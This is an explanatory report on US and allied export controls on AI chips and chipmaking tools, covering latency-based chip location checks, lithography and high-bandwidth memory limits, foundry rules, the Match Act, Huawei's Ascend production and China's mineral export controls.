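If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because the exchange would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is near the server testing it, because someone hiding the chip's location can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. A slow reply reveals little, since one that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from Johor over a busy network. The checker therefore needs servers reasonably close to where the chips are supposed to be, and has to repeat the test and keep the fastest result. This method is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

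Supporters say that the technology for checking a chip's location mostly exists already. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips as a physicist and backs the House bill, argued in 2025 that Nvidia's chips already had much of what was needed. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that lets customers see where their chips are and would be available first for Blackwell.

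But it is much easier to build a tool that helps customers find their own chips than one that works when the owner is trying to defeat it. The check depends on the key staying secret, because someone who copied it could respond from anywhere. A chip disconnected from the internet doesn't respond at all. BIS could treat a missing response as a warning, but some honest customers, such as banks and defence ministries, keep their systems offline on purpose. If 1 per cent of a million exported chips failed the test for innocent reasons, officials would have 10,000 to investigate. They could manage that if the failures were concentrated in a few data centres, but probably not if they were scattered.

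If new hardware were required, it would take years to appear in products, while new software for chips that already have a secure key could be ready within months. The software could also cover some chips that are already abroad if their owners installed it, but the owners of smuggled chips would not.

Nvidia's broader objection is about trust. In August 2025 it said that its chips had no kill switches or hidden access and should never have them, because hackers could use them too. This objection doesn't apply to the basic proposal, since a location check need not include a way to shut the chip down. But foreign buyers may doubt that Washington would stop at location checks, especially after Beijing's accusations about the H20. An American law that requires tracking would therefore give sellers of Huawei chips a strong selling point.

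That cost would be easier to justify if location checks dealt with most of the computing power that Chinese companies get abroad. The checks would make large-scale smuggling considerably harder, because a thousand chips smuggled out of Malaysia would stop responding from there. But chips in Johor that a Chinese company rents would pass every check, so officials would still have to learn about the tenant from the data centre's records.

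## Chipmaking machines, memory and the allies who supply them

Export licences and location checks can't keep Chinese buyers from getting chips made and sold in China. If Chinese factories could make plenty of accelerators as good as Nvidia's, a ban on selling Nvidia's would achieve little. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes domestic production as another way for China to obtain advanced chips, and BIS has controlled exports of the machines used to make such chips since October 2022.

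American companies make only some of those machines. A Chinese factory that cannot buy an etching machine from Lam Research in California might get one from Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASML, TSMC and two of the three big HBM makers are also based outside the United States, so Washington needs either help from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan or laws that bind companies there.

### What a lithography machine does

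A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The factory then etches or adds material according to the pattern, and repeats the process for dozens of layers. The finest line that a machine can print in a repeating pattern has a width of

R = k × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. Engineers can reduce the factor k by clever design, but not below 0.25 in a single exposure.

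Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for printing fine features use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of them, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture (NA) to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

| Machine | Limit for one exposure | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | 10 nm | none; the Dutch have barred them since 2019 |
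| Newer immersion DUV | 36 nm | Dutch licence needed since September 2023 |
| Older immersion DUV | 36 nm | Dutch licence needed since September 2024 |
| DUV without immersion | 52 nm | mostly unrestricted |

"7-nanometre" is a marketing label, and the finest wires in such a chip are about 20 nanometres wide. An immersion machine can't print wires that fine in one exposure, but a factory can build up the pattern in several exposures, each slightly offset from the last. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, so the lack of EUV does not keep China from making chips of that kind.

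Making chips this way is expensive. Industry insiders estimate that about 40 per cent of the chips on a wafer made this way in China are usable, compared with a norm of 80 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. On a wafer with room for 60 large processors, that means 24 good ones instead of 48. If the factory also needs twice as many exposures, each lithography machine supports only a quarter as many good processors. David Dai of the broker Bernstein, quoted in the same article, thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with their current machines.

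### From American rules to allied ones

The October 2022 rule required licences for certain American chipmaking machines. It also restricted supplies of any kind to Chinese factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips beyond set limits, and restricted the help American citizens and residents could give those factories. American toolmakers withdrew staff from some Chinese plants within days, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could continue doing business there.

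Japan and the Netherlands agreed in early 2023 to impose controls of their own. In July Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. Its government said it had no particular country in mind, but it eased exports to 42 friendly places, and China was not among them. In September the Netherlands began to require licences for newer immersion lithography machines.

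The next month, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more machines to the American list. BIS also claimed authority over some older immersion machines if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. A year later, the Dutch government started licensing those models itself. The restriction on ASML hardly changed, but the Dutch could again decide how to apply it.

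A licence requirement still allows approved sales, and Chinese factories that made older types of chips kept buying machines. According to Hindustan Times, China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The buyers stocked up partly because they expected tighter controls.

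In December 2024, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), and created two more foreign direct product rules. These can cover a foreign machine because it contains a chip that nobody could have made without American technology. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt because they had their own controls, but South Korea, Taiwan and Israel were not. BIS also confirmed that the controls on a product apply to the software keys that unlock or renew it, which matters for chip-design software sold by subscription.

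### Why memory limits the number of accelerators

The same rule introduced a control on high-bandwidth memory. BIS measures memory bandwidth density, the rate at which a stack of memory transfers data divided by its area, and requires a licence above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. The H200's six stacks supply 4,800 gigabytes a second between them, or 800 each, and a stack covers roughly 110 square millimetres:

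800 ÷ 110 ≈ 7.3

HBM2, a much older generation, scores about 2.8, so the limit covers nearly all HBM on the market. A typical graphics-memory chip scores about 0.4.

Exporters of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China have had to comply with US controls since 31 December 2024. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the HBM control is in entry 3A090.c, beside those for accelerators. It applies to SK Hynix and Samsung as well as Micron, because the foreign direct product rule covers memory made in Korea with American machines. It does not cover memory already packaged with a processor, because BIS controls the combined product according to the processor's performance. Nvidia could therefore ship an H20 to China containing HBM that SK Hynix could not freely sell there separately.

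A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can limit how many AI accelerators a country produces, however many processors it makes. If Chinese factories made 300,000 working processors a year and each needed six stacks of HBM, a supply of 600,000 stacks would be enough for only 100,000 accelerators. Ordinary memory is hard to substitute because matching an H200's bandwidth would take about 75 graphics-memory chips at 64 gigabytes a second each, and that many can't fit close to the processor.

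HBM is also hard to make. The manufacturer thins several memory chips, makes thousands of tiny vertical connections through them, and bonds them into a stack. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer in an eight-layer stack has a 99 per cent chance of success, 92 per cent of stacks work, but if the chance falls to 95 per cent, only 66 per cent do. A company new to the process would therefore waste a lot of memory while it learned.

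Chinese companies stockpiled foreign HBM before the deadline, so the limit took time to have its full effect. It remains one of the strongest controls because the three big HBM makers all have plenty of other customers.

### Who may order an advanced chip

Chinese designers could still order processors from TSMC if the chips stayed below the performance limits. Foundries, which make chips designed by other companies, had to rely largely on what customers told them. In 2024 engineers took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a processor made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC had apparently made the processor for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei.

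BIS had told foundries to treat a chip as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and used HBM. But chips well below 50 billion can exceed the performance limits. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800, so a chip of the same design with 50 billion would reach

15,800 × 50 ÷ 80 ≈ 9,900

This is twice the main threshold of 4,800. BIS (2025) also found that foundries had trouble judging a chip's performance from its design file, and a contract might not let them examine the file. A customer could order chips below the warning level and have another company combine them into a more powerful product.

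The foundry rule of January 2025 reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company has to presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a data-centre accelerator that needs a licence, unless one of three things happens:

- A designer that BIS has approved, or one that counts as "authorised", vouches for the chip's performance.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed places, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
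- A packaging company approved by BIS confirms the same.

BIS was replacing facts that are easy to misstate with ones that are easy to check, since the foundry knows which process it used and somebody can count the transistors. These are crude proxies for performance. A phone processor can have 20 billion transistors and be useless in a data centre, while a 30-billion-transistor chip of the H100's design would have a TPP of about 5,900, which is over the threshold. That chip would still legally need a licence, but the foundry would no longer have to presume so.

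Small designers without approval relied mostly on the second and third routes, according to the Korean newspaper report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung.

The November 2026 rule closed both routes for designers that are based in, or have a parent company in, China, other countries on several BIS lists, or the five countries newly subject to licensing. This reflects concern that Chinese owners were setting up companies in Southeast Asia and splitting designs into chips below the transistor limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS also added a worldwide licence requirement for chips classed as data-centre accelerators whose designer is neither approved nor authorised.

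TSMC immediately stopped affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Those customers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until then. No company from mainland China is on the list of approved designers. Samsung, which also runs a foundry, halted some shipments too, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

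The change also affects companies with no connection to China. To be authorised, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country on either of two BIS lists of close partners. Israel is on neither, and it is on one of the lists of countries that lose the other two routes. Previously, an Israeli start-up that wanted TSMC to make a networking chip with 10 billion transistors could have let TSMC count the transistors. Holland & Knight warns that designers based in Israel face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

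Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also held some shipments for non-Chinese customers, and suggests that every designer using these processes now needs an approved designer's certificate. That overstates the rule, because a company based in Germany whose parent is also based there can still use the transistor count. The reported delays are still plausible, since TSMC has to check each customer's ownership before it knows which rules apply.

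German and Taiwanese designers that want to stay authorised must apply to BIS for approval by 31 December 2026, a deadline BIS extended from April, according to the Federal Register. An applicant keeps its authorised status for only 180 days after applying, so one that applies on the last day will need a decision by about the end of June 2027.

### The Korean plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China that depend on American equipment. BIS exempted them from the worst effects of the 2022 rule for a year, then in October 2023 gave them standing authorisation to receive machines and parts. In August 2025 it announced that it would end that authorisation on 31 December.

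Since then, both companies have had to apply every year for licences to install American equipment there, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*. BIS said it would not license upgrades or expansion. Yet Samsung's plant in Xi'an, which makes about 40 per cent of its NAND (memory that stores data when the power is off), is moving from chips with about 200 layers to chips with 286. Samsung says this upgrade complies with US rules and adds no capacity. Reuters could not establish which licences Samsung had received.

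SK Hynix has had less success expanding its plant in Dalian. Its subsidiary Solidigm wants to fill empty space in the plant with American machines, and argues that the income would help pay for two factories in New York costing about $45 billion. The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that Kessler of BIS has refused to allow more American tools for expansion, though the Commerce Department has not formally rejected the application. The two sides are separately negotiating a 2027 licence just to maintain the plant.

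An annual licence lets Washington ask for something every year. It also leaves the companies unable to plan, because a memory factory takes more than a year to pay for itself. SK Hynix can respond by holding back investment, which gives some support to the argument in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026).

The restrictions have already helped Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese competitor that reached 38.5 per cent of China's NAND market in the second quarter while Samsung and SK Hynix lost share. YMTC has grown even though it is itself subject to US controls. For NAND, at least, it is hard to see how American security benefits when the Korean plants fall behind YMTC.

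### The Match Act

The Match Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) is meant to make allies' export controls as strict as America's. Senators from both parties introduced it in April 2026, and it is now set to go into the defence bill. The Senate text names Huawei, YMTC and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, and covers all immersion DUV machines.

Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, says American officials would first have 150 days to negotiate comparable controls with allies, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. If the bill became law in late December, the deadline would fall in late May 2027, or in late August with the full extension. After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to the foreign companies directly if further delay would materially harm national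 security.

The Senate text also required licences for repairs, software updates and other services at listed Chinese factories, and required officials to refuse those licences. Eastland reports that negotiators have since softened this part, so that companies will need US permission to service restricted machines but the law will not ban them from doing so.

That concession may matter more than the limits on new sales. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), YMTC and the Chinese memory maker CXMT have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Without ASML's maintenance, however, the quality of Chinese factories' output would start to decline within 12 to 18 months.

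Servicing chipmaking machines gives Washington continuing leverage, as renting out chips to run models does, and a total ban would use up that leverage at once. Hindustan Times quotes a pseudonymous lithography specialist who expects the machines would pass after a ban to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. Allowing servicing with permission that officials can withdraw keeps Chinese factories dependent for longer, but it also keeps their machines running.

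The Dutch government wants to stop the bill, as foreign minister Tom Berendsen said openly during a visit to Beijing on 25 November. His ministry accepts controls but prefers to judge licences case by case and insists that these decisions are national ones. It called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Japan has likewise kept its controls under its own law since 2023, without naming China.

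### What the allies lose and gain

According to Zhang, China provided 29.1 per cent of ASML's net sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion of €32.7 billion. IO+ puts the share at 33 per cent, probably because that figure excludes servicing and counts only machines. ASML expects China's share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026. Tokyo Electron depends more on China, earning roughly two-fifths of its revenue there in the year to March 2025.

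IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. Roger Dassen, the company's finance chief, said that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. The lost revenue would equal nearly three-quarters of ASML's expected sales in China, so he was presumably counting lost machine sales as well as servicing. The softer version of the bill will cost ASML much less if Washington grants most requests for permission.

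ASML can probably survive the loss. If its total sales in 2026 are at least as high as in 2025, a fall in China's share to 20 per cent means that other customers have already replaced about €3 billion of Chinese business. The longer-term danger is competition from Chinese suppliers, whose share of the country's chipmaking-equipment market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Bernstein's figures in Hindustan Times. Dassen argues that the bill would speed up this growth. It probably would, but Beijing was paying for domestic machines before the bill existed, and kept doing so even though China was able to buy 340 DUV machines.

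Some allied companies also gain from the controls. If YMTC and CXMT cannot expand, Samsung and SK Hynix will face less competition from cheap Chinese memory chips in a few years. Their customers would pay more, since memory is in short supply. China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it needs DUV machines to make more. American toolmakers would compete on fairer terms with foreign rivals, one of the bill's stated aims, but Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would gain very little.

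Foreign toolmakers have a reason to remove American parts from their machines, as companies warned BIS after the 2022 rule, but doing so is difficult. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and replacing them would take many years. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, already makes suitable lasers for DUV machines. But under the broad test that BIS adopted in December 2024, a single control chip made by TSMC on American equipment can bring a whole machine under US law. To avoid this, a toolmaker would have to replace nearly every chip in its machine with one made without American tools, and the factories that come closest to working without those tools are in China.

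Buyers of chipmaking machines can reduce their exposure to US controls more easily, by choosing non-American suppliers. Samsung and SK Hynix need annual licences to install American etching machines in their Chinese plants, so a Japanese or Korean machine that does the same job is worth more to them than it was in 2022. If the Match Act extends US controls to those machines, that advantage will shrink, and allied toolmakers will have less chance to profit from it.

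## China's import limits, home-made chips and countermeasures

Most American rules are aimed at Chinese companies that want more American technology than Washington allows, but the Chinese government wants those companies to use less of it. After the United States reopened sales of the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 in January 2026, much of the restriction came from Beijing. The Chinese government also promotes domestic substitutes and controls the export of minerals that American manufacturers need.

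### Why Beijing turned chips away

Many customers cancelled their H20 contracts after Chinese regulators advised against the chip in August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. When President Trump approved the H200 that December, officials from China's planning agency and its industry ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they wanted and what for. The officials were considering requiring importers to also invest in Chinese accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend series or Cambricon's chips.

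The first H200s entered China under individual import licences in August 2026. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. This condition may help explain the stockpile that Reuters later reported in Hong Kong, which Beijing treats as outside the mainland but which counts as China under US export rules.

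Support for domestic chipmakers best explains this policy, including officials' preference for using H200s mainly in training, where Chinese chips are weakest. An outright ban would have hurt Chinese AI developers, while unrestricted imports would have taken customers from Huawei.

Beijing also had security worries. Its internet regulator asked whether Nvidia's location-checking software was a backdoor into the chips, and officials reportedly feared that the chips could be tampered with during their compulsory stop in the United States. Nvidia says the software is optional and cannot disable a chip. These worries are a good reason to keep Nvidia chips out of government systems, but they don't explain why Beijing let private companies train their most valuable models on them.

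Bargaining is the hardest motive to establish. Beijing can grant or withhold import licences during trade talks, and it granted the first ones a month before Xi Jinping visited Washington, though the timing could be a coincidence. But the import limits do weaken one source of US leverage, because Washington gains little by offering H200s to a government that is already turning most of them away.

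### Counting Chinese accelerators

Opponents of the controls have quoted a figure of 572,000 Huawei accelerators in the debate over the defence bill. It comes from a report by the market research firm IDC on shipments in China in the first half of 2026, which Baptista and Pan saw for *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. IDC gave unit counts for Nvidia and Huawei; the other counts below are calculated by applying its percentages to the total of 2.008 million.

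| Maker | Share | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |

Huawei had shipped just over 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 per cent, but it was still the largest single supplier. Hardly any of its chips can have been H200s, since Beijing did not start letting those in until August. Most were probably graphics cards slow enough to need no US licence. IDC did not say which models it had counted or whether it had included smuggled ones.

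The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites a much higher estimate, that Huawei could hold 60 per cent of the market by the end of 2026. It also puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at about $12 billion for the year, up from $7.5 billion. That is 24 per cent of the $50 billion that Jensen Huang thinks the Chinese market could be worth, so the 60 per cent estimate must refer to a narrower market.

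Huawei didn't necessarily make all its chips in China. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Huawei got about 3 million pieces of processor silicon from TSMC through a Chinese proxy company, with about as much combined computing power as a million H100s. Each Ascend 910C contains two of these pieces, so Huawei could have had enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs. IDC counted the chips Huawei shipped, which may include silicon that TSMC made two years earlier.

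### Chip against chip

The next table uses Huawei's announced specifications and the Chinese prices that Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* reported in September 2026. The H200's price is what Nvidia planned to charge in December 2025.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 12,500 | about 8,000 | about 8,000 | about 15,800 | about 36,000 |
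| Memory (GB) | 128 | 128 | 144 | 141 | up to 192 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Price in China | $16,400 | $12,000 | $37,000 | $27,000 | no legal sales |

Huawei's newest chips do less arithmetic than the 910C, but they add circuits for 8-bit and 4-bit number formats that the 910C lacks. The 950DT also has faster memory, which makes it better at running models. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports the controls, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. This matches the specifications, since the B300's TPP of 60,000 is 4.8 times the 910C's and 7.5 times the 950DT's.

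Huawei plans a faster chip every year. The Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027, several months early, followed by the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Each generation should roughly double the computing power of the last. Starting from 8,000, three doublings give

8,000 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64,000

Huawei would therefore reach the B300's level in 2029, about four years after Nvidia.

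Beijing's import limits help Huawei compete with Nvidia on price. At $27,000, an H200 would give a buyer 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's best chip, the 950DT, along with faster memory. But on the unofficial market an H200 costs more than $110,000, including its share of the server, which makes the 950DT the better buy. If Beijing let in the H200s that Washington has approved, demand for the 950DT could fall sharply.

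Those H200s would also have added a great deal of computing power. The 579,868 that BIS had approved by May come to about 9.2 billion TPP. Huawei's shipments for the half-year come to less, whichever model they were:

572,000 × 12,500 ≈ 7.2 billion TPP, if all were 910Cs

572,000 × 8,000 ≈ 4.6 billion TPP, if all were 950PRs

According to TrendForce, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia and AMD together applied to sell slightly more than 3 million chips, but Washington refused most of them and Beijing held back most of the rest.

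### A few per cent of American output

Three groups have estimated Huawei's total production, all of them well below what its share of the Chinese market might suggest.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, on the generous assumption that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The Institute for Progress compared Huawei with all American companies. According to Feith, it estimated that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 1 to 2 per cent of the American companies' 6.89 million.

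IDC's count can be used as a rough check on the Institute for Progress's range. If Huawei ships as many chips in the second half of 2026 as in the first, its total for the year will be equivalent to between 150,000 and 240,000 B300s. That is around or above the top of that range, but only 2 to 3.5 per cent of the American figure. This estimate could be too high, since IDC may have counted older or low-end cards. The four other Chinese makers in the table shipped about 380,000 chips in total. Even if each of those matched one of Huawei's, the five companies together would reach at most about 6 per cent of the American figure.

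China's stock of chips is also small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, a share that had been falling. China had a much larger share of Epoch AI's earlier list of large AI systems, which was far less complete.

### Yield, memory and rising prices

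Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC can't make chips finer than 7 nanometres because it can't buy the machines to do so, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Huawei can't get much more performance from each square millimetre of silicon, so it has to use more silicon, and the production lines reportedly waste more than half of what they process.

Memory is an even tighter limit for now. The Epoch AI estimate of just under 4 per cent assumes that Huawei supplements Chinese HBM with stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM and with slower memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. So roughly three-quarters of what Huawei can make in 2026 depends on memory other than Chinese HBM. The stockpiles will eventually run out, and Washington could reduce smuggling with better enforcement.

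The shortage is already raising prices in China. Chipmakers there have turned to the grey market for HBM, where it often costs several times what buyers outside China pay, Ámbito reported. Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 20 to 50 per cent in under two months, and Cambricon quoted 20 to 30 per cent more for its next chip. Huawei says it designed the two kinds of HBM used in the 950 series, but it has not said who makes them or where. If a Chinese factory can make them in quantity, the estimates above are too low.

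In early December the Russian site Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани* cited Huawei's rotating chairman Xu Zhijun as saying demand for the 950 series far exceeded supply. Large shipments of 950DT systems for training were not due until the end of the year or early 2027.

### 384 chips in place of 72

Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, on sale since 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs so that software can use them almost as one large accelerator. Nvidia's comparable product at the time, the GB200 NVL72, joined 72 Blackwells. The consultancy SemiAnalysis published estimates for both systems in April 2025.

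| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 300 | 180 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | 14 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 1,229 | 576 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 |
| Power per petaflop (kW) | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic but draws almost four times the power, partly because its chips are weaker and partly because of how they are linked. Nvidia fits its 72 chips into one rack, where short copper cables can connect them. Huawei's system fills 16 racks, which are too far apart for copper at these speeds, so it needs thousands of optical transceivers, each of which uses power and can fail.

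To match one 72-chip Nvidia system at 16-bit work, a buyer would need 60 per cent of a CloudMatrix, or about 230 chips drawing 335 kilowatts. The extra 190 kilowatts would cost about $130,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which China can afford and which is small beside the millions that either system costs. It would be harder for China to obtain the 230 chips, which together need 460 pieces of processor silicon as well as HBM.

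The comparison also overstates Huawei's relative performance, because many models run well on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's system does about 720 petaflops in that format. Huawei's CloudMatrix does roughly 600 at 8 bits, and its 910C chips run no faster at lower precision.

In September 2025 Huawei described links connecting up to 15,488 chips, according to Philenews' *Huawei διπλασιάζει την παραγωγή AI τσιπ προκαλώντας την Nvidia*, and a year later it promised clusters of up to 100,000. If the chips were 950DTs, a cluster of that size would have the same TPP as about 50,000 H200s. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. These would cost about 40 billion yuan ($6 billion) at list price. Their combined TPP would match that of roughly 81,000 H200s, slightly more than the 75,000 Washington approved for Alibaba.

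These would be large clusters by Chinese standards. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

### Software, and who trains on Huawei

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. A developer can write a model in PyTorch as usual, and an adapter passes each operation to CANN, which looks for a ready-made routine to run it on an Ascend chip. If the routine is missing or slow, someone has to write a new one in Huawei's own programming language. CUDA users face this problem much less often because CUDA's libraries are far more complete. Huawei promised in August 2025 to publish CANN's source code, partly so that outsiders would help fill the gaps.

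The gaps matter less for running a finished model, which repeats a limited set of operations that engineers can tune one by one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reported that Ascend and Cambricon chips had begun running some of China's best open models. DeepSeek later optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips and CANN, which brought Huawei orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. DeepSeek had written parts of V3 in Nvidia's low-level language, so a company that relies heavily on Nvidia for training can evidently still move its other work to different chips.

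Training models has been harder to move to Chinese chips than running them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, but went back to Nvidia after repeated failures. A year later, DeepSeek and other leading developers were still training on Nvidia chips and using Chinese ones mainly to run models, according to Inc. Russia.

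Training on Ascend chips is possible, though. Huawei reported in May 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips running at 30 per cent of their peak speed. The speech company iFlytek has trained its models on Huawei hardware, and in January 2026 Zhipu released an image generator trained entirely on Ascend chips. All three companies are on the US Entity List and are the least able to buy American chips legally. Companies that could still get Nvidia chips mostly kept using them, even though Beijing encouraged them to switch.

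### Minerals as a counterweight

China's strongest response to the chip controls has been to restrict mineral exports. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium, used in radar and power electronics, and germanium, used in infrared lenses and optical fibre. In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration restricted HBM, China banned most exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond. In April 2025, after Trump's tariffs, it began requiring licences for seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets.

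The broadest measure followed that October, and it closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. A $1 million machine could have come under Chinese law because its magnets contained $1,000 of this material, even if it was being shipped from Germany to Texas. China also planned to review applications involving advanced chips case by case.

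Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of that month, and China suspended some of these measures for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspensions, but only until January.

| Chinese control | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export licences for gallium, germanium and antimony | in force |
| Ban on sending those minerals to the United States (December 2024) | suspended to 27 January 2027 |
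| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military (December 2024) | in force |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | in force |
| Wider rare-earth controls (October 2025) | suspended to 10 January 2027 |

The trade truce also runs to 10 January, so the suspension of the mineral ban would outlast it by 17 days. The suspension covers only one clause of the 2024 announcement, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said that China had paused some restrictions aimed at the United States but kept its licensing system. Beijing can therefore still delay shipments and learn from licence applications which foreign factories depend on the minerals.

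China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite but mines only 36 per cent of its antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The newspaper says Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. Washington reversed its position on the H20 during talks over rare-earth magnets, so China's minerals may have helped the country gain access to a chip that Beijing then told companies not to buy.

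China's leverage has the same weakness as America's, because each use of it gives buyers a reason to find another supplier. The weakness may be greater for minerals. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and other countries willing to pay more could extract it at existing refineries within a few years, which is less time than anyone would need to replace ASML.

### The reply to the November rule

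BIS announced its rule on rented chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The day after the announcement, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and departing from what the two leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The spokesperson said China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way".

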